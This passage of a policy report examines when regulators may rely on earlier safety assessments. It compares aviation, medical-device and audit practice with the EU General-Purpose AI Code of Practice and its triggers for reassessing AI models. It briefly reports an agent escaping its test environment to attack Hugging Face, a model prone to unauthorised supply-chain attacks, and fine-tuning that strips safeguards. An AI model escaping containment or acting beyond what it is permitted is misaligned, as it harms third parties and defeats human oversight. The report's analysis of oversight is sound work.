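Other authorities could still change their minds after validation. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and EASA did so a day later, both before the FAA. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. EASA waited until January 2021, when it had finished its own review of the design, and said it would look more closely at future US projects. EASA could do this only because it had kept its own engineers and legal power to decide.

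### Medical devices

Most medical devices that need clearance before sale in the US reach the market through a comparison with an earlier device, a route called 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

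The FDA's kind of reliance is riskier than WHO's because the FDA uses a conclusion about one product to help clear another, while a regulator that follows WHO's guidance uses an assessment of the same product. The EU code's comparison of a new AI model with a safe reference model is similar to the FDA's approach.

The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. Small differences can then add up to a large one, even if every comparison in the chain is reasonable. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in the New England Journal of Medicine, traced the ancestry of a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy. The chain of 95 devices spanned more than five decades and led back to metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. DePuy recalled its hip in 2010, when about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five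 years.

Heneghan and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse. The clearance of 61 products ultimately depended on two devices from 1985 and 1996, and the manufacturer withdrew the later one in 1999. For the products that researchers eventually tested in randomised trials, results appeared a median of five years after clearance.

These cases show how a chain can fail but not how often. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of 113 serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k). Most devices use this route, so that share is weak evidence about relative risk. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) made a more useful comparison in the medical journal JAMA, finding that devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious class of recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as devices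 whose predicates had not. Some of the difference may arise because certain types of device are inherently dangerous. Even so, a recalled predicate is a clear reason to look more closely at a new device. A recall does not by itself stop manufacturers from using a device as a predicate.

The FDA now clears AI products in the same way. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts over 1,200 AI-enabled devices, 96% of them cleared through 510(k). The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI products cleared between 2019 and 2021 had an immediate predicate that did not use machine learning.

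Kim argues that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning, because a trained model is a statistical construct and not a fixed set of instructions. This argument seems too sweeping for narrow products. If two programs look for the same fracture in the same kind of X-ray, a regulator can compare their error rates on the same images. The comparison is much weaker when the predicate is an ordinary measuring tool, since a regulator can learn little from its record about how a trained model will perform on new patients. Recalls give this concern some practical support. Lee and colleagues (2025), in JAMA Health Forum, linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance.

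An older case shows why software needs testing in the system that will run it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Kim attributes the deaths to reusing software from an earlier machine without fully checking for incompatibilities. The earlier machine had hardware that could block a dangerous dose, so errors in its software had done little harm. The Therac-25 lacked that hardware and relied on software alone to prevent overdoses.

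A manufacturer must seek a new FDA clearance if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. For AI devices, the FDA can approve a plan for certain changes in advance.

Device regulators also use the kind of reliance WHO recommends. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) promotes it as a response to complex technology and limited resources. Singapore offers a shortened evaluation for devices that certain foreign regulators have authorised, but only if the intended use is identical.

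### Company accounts

Auditors often have to use work done by others. A multinational company may have subsidiaries in dozens of countries, each with a local auditor. The international auditing standards make the group auditor responsible for the opinion on the whole company. The group auditor must establish that the local auditors are competent and independent, and must direct, supervise and review their work rather than just accept their signed reports.

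The collapse of Parmalat, an Italian food company, shows how relying on another auditor's work can go wrong. Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, and Deloitte's Italian firm used its conclusions in auditing the group. The subsidiary claimed to have €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America. In December 2003 the bank said that the account did not exist and that the letter confirming it was a forgery. The fraud had misled Grant Thornton's firm, so it affected both firms' audit opinions.

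The standards are stricter about a company's internal auditors, who have useful knowledge but work for the company under examination. An external auditor must assess whether they are competent, objective and systematic, and then repeat some of their work. The external auditor may rely on them less when a question involves more judgement or carries a higher risk of serious error. A regulator could treat AI developers' tests of their own models in the same way.

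Auditing rules let an auditor rely on last year's test of a company's control, such as its control over payments, if the control has not changed. The auditor must look for evidence that nothing has changed, and must test the control again at least once in every third audit. A control that has changed in a relevant way needs a new test, and so does any control over a significant risk, however recently it was tested.

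Other rules cover the period after the last test. When a company outsources a task such as payroll, the payroll provider's auditor may issue a report on the provider's controls from January to September. A customer whose financial year ends in December then has a three-month gap. The provider often covers it with a "bridge letter" stating that its controls have not materially changed. But the letter comes from the provider, not its auditor, so the customer's auditor may need further evidence, especially if the gap is long.

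An auditor must also check for important events that occurred between the end of the financial year and the date of the audit report. After that date, auditors have no duty to keep looking, but they must act if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report. When a company sells securities, US standards allow its auditors to tell the underwriters that nothing has come to their attention to suggest certain later changes in the company's finances, but only if fewer than 135 days have passed since the end of the last period they examined.

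### Where AI models fall short

The five systems share several conditions for relying on earlier work. The person relying on it can find out what the first examiner looked at and what standard they applied. Someone has checked that the examiner is competent and reasonably independent, and can see the evidence behind the conclusion. There is also a way to learn about later changes, and the person relying on the work remains responsible and can reopen the question. The failures above mostly occurred where one of these conditions was met formally but not in practice.

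A legislature could put some of this in place for AI fairly quickly by giving regulators access to test records and requiring developers to report changes. Inspecting the testers would take longer, and an inspection programme can exist for decades and still reach few laboratories, as the EPA's has.

The conditions AI models meet least well are that the product tested is the same as the product under review and that there are agreed test methods. A regulator can identify a medicine by its molecule, but an AI model is harder to define. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives this as one reason why drug-style approval fits the most advanced AI poorly. A regulator could define the product as one exact configuration, much as WHO does for diagnostic tests, but a developer that updates its model every few weeks would then rarely have a result it could reuse. If the regulator instead accepted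 results for any version sold under the same name, it could repeat the FAA's mistake with MCAS and approve a version that nobody had properly assessed.

Agreeing on test methods is even harder, because it requires some shared view of what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators usually know which harms are likely, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. The possible harms from advanced AI are much less certain. AI tests also become outdated faster. The OECD amends its guidelines almost every year, but AI models solved the Zero Energy hacking test within months.

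For chemicals, the OECD keeps its rules for running a laboratory separate from its test guidelines, and it has revised the laboratory rules only once since 1981. AI evaluators could likewise agree on how to plan a test, identify the configuration, keep the original records and have someone independent check the work, even while the tests keep changing. A regulator could then trust that a result was an honest record of what happened, but would still have to decide whether the test was the right one.

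## When does the EU code let an earlier AI assessment stand?

The most detailed rules on reusing an AI assessment are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on reuse. That chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed it would cover 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. A developer that has not signed must show another way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

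### Assessments that are "still appropriate"

Before putting a model on the market, a developer must complete a full risk assessment. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds protections and starts again. Every developer must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Later events can require the developer to repeat the process, but the developer need not redo parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

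The developer must still go through all four steps, though it can use earlier results in some of them. If it gives an existing model a web browser, for example, it would probably have to repeat its hacking evaluation, because the browser could help with an attack. An earlier test of the model's virology knowledge without tools would still be accurate, but the developer might need to add a test with the browser switched on.

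The code has no checklist for when an old assessment stops being appropriate, and the developer makes that judgement first. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The code's standards for evaluations also limit what a developer can reuse. Testers must be at least as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and must give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in use. A hacking test that met this standard a year ago may not meet it now, even for the same model, because attackers have better tools.

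### Comparing a new model with an accepted one

A new model has no earlier assessment of its own, but Appendix 2 of the code lets its developer compare it with a "safe reference model" and claim lighter duties if the new model is a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for lighter duties on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

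A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about it, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

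The second condition makes it hard to use another company's model as the reference. The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. It assumes they know enough about another company's model only if they have everything they would need to carry out the full assessment themselves, including the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but they may not know how it was trained.

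The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the model's risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model's scores on lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
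3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

A smaller, cheaper version of an accepted model might easily meet the benchmark condition. But if the developer planned to release the weights, the new model would probably fail one of the other two conditions, because users could remove its safeguards.

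The benchmark condition covers only capabilities, so a change in propensity, such as GPT-6 Astra's greater tendency to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, can count only under the third condition. That condition refers to "known" differences, so a developer could benefit from not looking for them. The developer must still run its own full evaluations, which reduces this risk.

Developers must also use a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. The code does not give a figure. If two models each complete about half of a benchmark's 200 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 5,000 tasks per model. The margin keeps a developer from using a small, noisy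 benchmark to claim that it found no real difference, because the developer would have to run more tasks or show that the new model scored clearly lower.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident gives good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers that relied on it then have six months to find another reference model or complete everything they skipped. Their newer models can stay on the market in the meantime. But if the incident suggests that a newer model's own risks are unacceptable, its developer must deal with them under the code's ordinary rules, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

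### What the status removes

A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer frees its developer from several duties:

- The developer need not have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk.
- It need not give outside evaluators free access after release. That access would otherwise include the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.
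- It need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified.
- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its general safety framework either.

The developer must still run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report. The report must explain how both models meet their conditions. The status therefore spares the developer little of its own testing and mainly reduces outside scrutiny.

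That is a significant loss, because developers have an interest in a reassuring result. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls their involvement a key element of assessing systemic risk. The argument for the exemption is that good evaluators are scarce and could spend their time on models that are more likely to be dangerous. That argument holds only if outsiders examined the reference model properly.

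No developer appears to have announced that it is using the status. This is weak evidence that none is using it, because a developer sends its justification to the AI Office and, with the status, doesn't have to publish a summary.

Some developers' safety frameworks contain a different kind of comparison, a "marginal-risk" clause, which covers cases where a developer considers going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A competitor's unsafe model could not serve as a reference model under Appendix 2, however similar it was to the developer's own.

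### Naming in advance what would undo the assessment

Each report to the AI Office must justify the developer's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

For example, a developer might argue that a model's hacking risk is acceptable because the model cannot break into a defended network without expert help. The developer could then state that the argument would no longer hold if someone showed that the model can do it alone, or if a new tool supplied the missing expertise. A regulator reading the report a year later could check whether either had happened before deciding whether to re-test.

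Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions the developer listed has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) have changed materially or will do so. This could result from further training, new tools or more computing power.
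3. People are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different products.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate. For instance, evaluation methods may have improved greatly, or the tests may have turned out to be a poor guide to behaviour in the real world.

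The last two can apply even if nobody has changed the model. An incident can also affect a company that was not involved. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Any other developer that knew its model had materially similar capabilities and propensities would have had reason to ask whether its own justification still held.

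If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a report update, it must finish the update and the underlying assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers a problem in a model already on sale, it only has to update the report within a "reasonable" time. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it, with a log of what changed and why.

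Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, whether or not anything has happened. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

These exceptions remove only the scheduled update, so the five grounds still apply. The first exception does not distinguish between small and large changes, so even a small gain in capability would rule it out. Under the third, a developer could still avoid the update if the gain counted as "minor" under Appendix 2.

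### References from before the code

A model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as a safe reference model even if nobody has assessed it under the code. The drafters' statement lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. An exception like this was probably necessary, since no model could have completed the new process on the day the code appeared.

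Older models may also have faced less legal pressure. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on sale then have a transition period, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer could therefore compare a new model with an older one that neither the code nor the Act had yet required anyone to assess.

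The other two conditions still apply, so a developer could not use an old model as a reference if it had good reason to think that model dangerous. The exception matters more for small, cheap models that perform about as well as the leading models of July 2025 than for today's most capable models, which far exceed that level and would fail the benchmark comparison. A developer could skip external evaluation of such a small model by relying on a reference model that external evaluators may never have examined.

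### How small gains add up

The allowance for minor increases creates a different problem if the reference model can change with every release. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 50% on a hacking benchmark. Its developer then releases ten more versions, each scoring 2 points higher than the last, so the tenth scores 70%. Suppose also that the developer treats any gain of up to 3 points as minor. This limit is only for illustration, because the code's test is whether the risk rises materially, and it sets no figure.

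| Version | Score | Gap if each version becomes the next reference | Gap if only fully assessed versions can be references | Result under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2 points | 2 points | Lighter duties |
| 2 | 54% | 2 points | 4 points | Full duties, then becomes the reference |
| 3 | 56% | 2 points | 2 points | Lighter duties |
| 4 | 58% | 2 points | 4 points | Full duties, then becomes the reference |
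| 10 | 70% | 2 points | 4 points | Full duties, then becomes the reference |

If each version can be the reference for the next, all ten qualify for lighter duties, and the developer never has to bring in external evaluators despite a total gain of 20 points. A similar chain of comparisons lay behind DePuy's artificial hip, under the US rule of substantial equivalence for medical devices. If only fully assessed versions can be references, versions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 need external evaluation. A newer version can still become the reference, but only after a new assessment has found the risks acceptable.

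The wording of the code favours the stricter rule. Unless a reference model predates the code, it must have completed the "full" assessment. The paragraph on losing reference status refers to "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This implies a model with lighter duties has not completed all of it, and so cannot be a reference for the next model. Under the recitals, readers should also interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A chain of comparisons that hid a 20-point gain would defeat that purpose.

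A developer could answer that the exemption from external evaluation is one of the assessment's own rules, so a model that qualified for it has met all the assessment's requirements. The code does not expressly rule this out. The glossary states that comparisons are between single model versions, which stops a developer from combining several versions into one convenient reference, but it does not specify which version to use.

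The stricter reading seems better. Under the code, readers are to follow the AI Office's guidance when interpreting it, so the Office could remove the doubt by issuing guidance that a model cannot be a reference if any part of its assessment was skipped because of a comparison.

Even under the looser reading, the code has other protections against drift. Developers must define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four main risks and decide whether each model's risks are acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements. If the danger threshold in the example were 65%, version 8, at 66%, should cross it regardless of its reference model. But the developer sets the tiers and runs the tests, and under the looser reading no external evaluator would have had to check the tiers or the tests since the original model.

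### What the Commission can check for itself

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists helping developers demonstrate compliance with the law among its objectives, but adds that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other developers. It is therefore relying on the code, but has not committed itself to recognising every assessment made under it.

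The AI Office can often check part of an assessment without running any tests. A developer's report must contain all the relevant evaluation results and explain how the testers elicited and scored the model's performance. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. The Office might learn from these records that a model failed a hacking task because its tools crashed.

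If the report leaves questions open, the Commission can request more documents or information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, a less formal exchange with the developer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. There are two grounds for doing so:

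- To check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- To investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The first ground is close to a legal rule on reliance, because the AI Office must try to answer the question from existing evidence before it tests the model. The second ground has no such condition, so the Office could investigate a systemic risk even if the developer's documents were complete. The words "in particular" mean that it does not have to wait for an alert.

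The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can also request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software send the model requests) or to its source code. The request must state its purpose and reasons, according to the text in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*.

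Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission request safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that obstructs an evaluation or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

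### The first months of enforcement

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions and about 20 companies had received copyright questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

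Several of the Commission's safety questions concerned the outside scrutiny that Appendix 2 can remove. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had asked developers how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored models after release. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. It also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation with the requests.

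Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them. According to Arab48, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies in October. It does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 yet. It has therefore followed the order in the Act's first ground, asking for documents before testing models.

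Documents may not be enough to show whether an assessment is worth relying on. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true of companies that have signed the code, because they must record their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and show these records to the AI Office if it asks. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and the public does not see the records it receives.

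Even full disclosure would not make the results comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they test for biological risks. If two companies both report low risk, the AI Office may be unable to tell whether their models are equally safe or one company used an easier test. The AI Office could run the same test on both models in an Article 92 evaluation.

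The Commission is preparing to do more of its own testing. It is building secure test environments so it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Finding staff may be harder. When the code appeared, its drafters supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that ordinary recruitment would lose many of the best candidates to the UK's AI Security Institute.

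## Which changes to a model call for a new assessment?

The EU code requires a developer to reopen an assessment when something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting a model's risks. Other laws and company policies use more specific triggers, meaning events or changes named in advance that call for a new assessment. These triggers are based on five things: how much training the developer has added, how much time has passed, what the model can now do, which tools and access it has, and what people use it for. Each trigger leaves out some changes that matter, so a regulator with an old evaluation needs to know which trigger the developer used. Even if the developer has reported nothing, the model may have changed in a way that the trigger doesn't cover.

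### Training effort

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of developers' early safety policies and found that they typically called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The interval between tests often depended on "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times the computing power and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

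Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, set the threshold at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, set it at a sixfold one. A developer that increased effective compute fivefold would have had to test again under the first two policies but not the third.

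These triggers are easy to apply because anyone with the training records can check the arithmetic, but the amount of computing used in training is an unreliable guide to danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. A brief round of fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) can also remove a model's safeguards while using almost no computing power.

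*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that in the EU, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The EU still uses computing power to decide when this has happened. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

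Few companies would spend that much on changing someone else's model, and harmful modifications usually cost far less. A regulator therefore can't assume a model is unchanged just because it has no new provider.

### Elapsed time

Requiring a new assessment after a fixed period avoids any need for judgement about the model. Anthropic's first policy also required an assessment every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company extended this to six months in October 2024, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than test thoroughly or improve their methods.

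The current version, 3.4, has dropped both the fourfold trigger and the six-month one. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report describes the models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a regulator should check that date as well as the publication date.

A regular review can catch developments outside the model, such as a new method of attack. But a developer can change the model the day after a review, and the next review may be months away.

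Exceptions can also weaken a time limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU code and California law, commits it to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code's own exception applies only if neither the model's capabilities nor its propensities have changed at all. If a model became more inclined to act without permission but no more capable, OpenAI could skip the update under its own wording, but not under this exception in the code. The AI Office could ask OpenAI, as a signatory, to follow the stricter version.

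### Measured capability

Developers have largely replaced computing multiples with judgements about capability. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the change in stages. By 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* promised to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more precise:

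1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company carries out a full assessment. It compares the model's abilities with levels at which the model could contribute to significant or severe harm.
2. After later rounds of training, it checks various versions for meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance. It considers general benchmark scores, along with the model's size, its origin and the kinds of data it handles.
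3. If it finds such a gain, it asks whether the gain could materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. It may run shortened versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.
4. If the answer is yes, it treats the new version as a substantial modification and decides whether to repeat the full assessment.

Google DeepMind measures each gain from the last version that had a full assessment. This prevents small gains from adding up without triggering a new assessment, which a loose reading of the EU code would allow. As a safety margin, the company also sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels. These are meant to warn it if a model might reach a danger level before the next full assessment.

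The first check is the weak point because general benchmark scores may barely change when a model becomes much better at one dangerous task, for example after further training on virology papers. The test also covers only capabilities, so it would not require a new assessment for a version with the same skills but worse behaviour.

Anthropic has two capability or risk triggers that apply between its regular reports. Under one, it must publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed in public. Earlier analyses count only if they covered chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (a model pursuing harmful aims of its own in an important setting) or automated research. As with Google DeepMind's test, gains across unanalysed models add up until they are significant enough to require a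 new analysis.

The rule for internal models covers misalignment and automated research but not weapons, probably because the public can't use these models. It applies when a model's risks, rather than its capabilities, significantly exceed those of every model already analysed. Anthropic has 30 days to publish after deciding that a model meets this description, so staff may have been using the model for some time before the 30 days begin.

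### Tools, access and safeguards

A model can become more dangerous without any further training. The *Preparedness Framework* therefore covers significant changes in how OpenAI makes an existing model available, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding important features. OpenAI must reassess the model if such a change means that the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies.

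The same framework covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) only if their capabilities rise "unexpectedly" and significantly. If the parent model was below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold, a distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This assumption is sensible for a compressed copy, which is unlikely to gain skills, but riskier for a fine-tuned one, since fine-tuning is often meant to teach the model something.

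Someone also has to notice an unexpected gain in capability before it can prompt a new assessment. Under OpenAI's newer governance framework, the company "may" run "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the model's risks have changed, but it is not required to.

CERRE proposes that regulators list the kinds of change that can affect an AI product's risks, including new tools, revised instructions, and changes to filters and other safeguards. Its list also includes organisational changes, which most companies' triggers for a new assessment don't cover. For instance, a developer could weaken its protections by handing monitoring to a less experienced team, even if the software stayed the same.

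A change to one system can also invalidate the assessment of another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients afterwards, using that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system now receives estimates that follow a different pattern from those used to validate it, so it may perform worse, even though its own vendor has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

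Similarly, CERRE points out that a developer selling access to a model through an API may be unable to monitor how all its customers use it. A rule that requires a new assessment when a model is given new tools works only if the person responsible for the assessment learns about the tools.

### Intended use

The EU AI Act has a rule for changes to high-risk AI systems, which are products used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and medical care. The rule covers the whole product, while the EU code covers the general-purpose model that may be inside it. Under changes that EU lawmakers agreed to in May 2026, the high-risk requirements will apply from late 2027 or 2028.

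Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it does either of two things:

- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, for example on accuracy, robustness or human oversight.
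- It alters the intended purpose for which someone assessed the system.

The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A customer that makes the change becomes the provider. But the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider, which may still believe that its assessment describes the system in use.

A new assessment need not repeat every test. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, on which this part of the Act draws, lets companies keep test results for aspects of a product that the modification did not affect. A regulator could do the same with AI evaluations, provided it can tell which results the change did not affect.

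CERRE illustrates the rule with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer makes only one of these smaller changes:

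- It uses the system for outside applicants to all its jobs.
- It retrains the system every so often on the latest 12 months of applications, which may change how accurately the system treats different groups.
- It lowers the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist.
- It accepts an update in which the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model.

The last case matters most for anyone relying on an evaluation of the model, because the part that produces the product's answers is new even though the product's name and purpose stay the same.

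It can also be unclear when a change takes effect. Companies often test a new version on some users to compare it with the old one. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Until the Commission clarifies this, some users of an assessed product may be using an unassessed version.

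The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots because they have no conformity assessment to start from. A company that turns one into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the chatbot. But if recruiters use an ordinary office chatbot to summarise CVs, it is hard to say whether the chatbot's purpose has changed. An AI agent might even start summarising CVs as part of a broader task, without anyone deciding to use it that way.

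The following table applies the five kinds of trigger to five illustrative changes.

| Change | Training effort | Elapsed time | Measured capability | Tools and access | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer increases effective compute fivefold | Yes, under a fourfold rule | At the next review | If scores rise enough | No | No |
| A brief fine-tune removes the model's refusals | No | At the next review | No | If the rule covers safeguards | No |
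| A customer gives the model a web browser | No | At the next review | Only if someone tests it with the browser | If the developer finds out | No |
| An employer uses a chatbot to rank applicants | No | At the next review | No | No | Yes |
| Outsiders find a better way to prompt the model | No | At the next review | Only if someone repeats the test | No | No |

Only a regular review would catch all five, and it might do so months late. A developer that relies on one of the other triggers needs a regular review as well.

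### Changes approved in advance

A change can also be assessed before it is made. The AI Act allows this for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, covered them in the first conformity assessment and documented them. Changes that don't meet these conditions can still be substantial modifications.

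This gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly, because a provider that foresees many possible changes in its first assessment will need fewer new assessments later. Whether that is safe depends on how thoroughly the assessor examined the planned changes.

The FDA has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and the FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and expects to extend it to a second make of X-ray machine. The process would work like this:

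1. In its application to sell the device, the manufacturer describes the specific change it intends to make. The device must keep the same intended use.
2. It sets out a protocol for making the change. This covers the data it will collect, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
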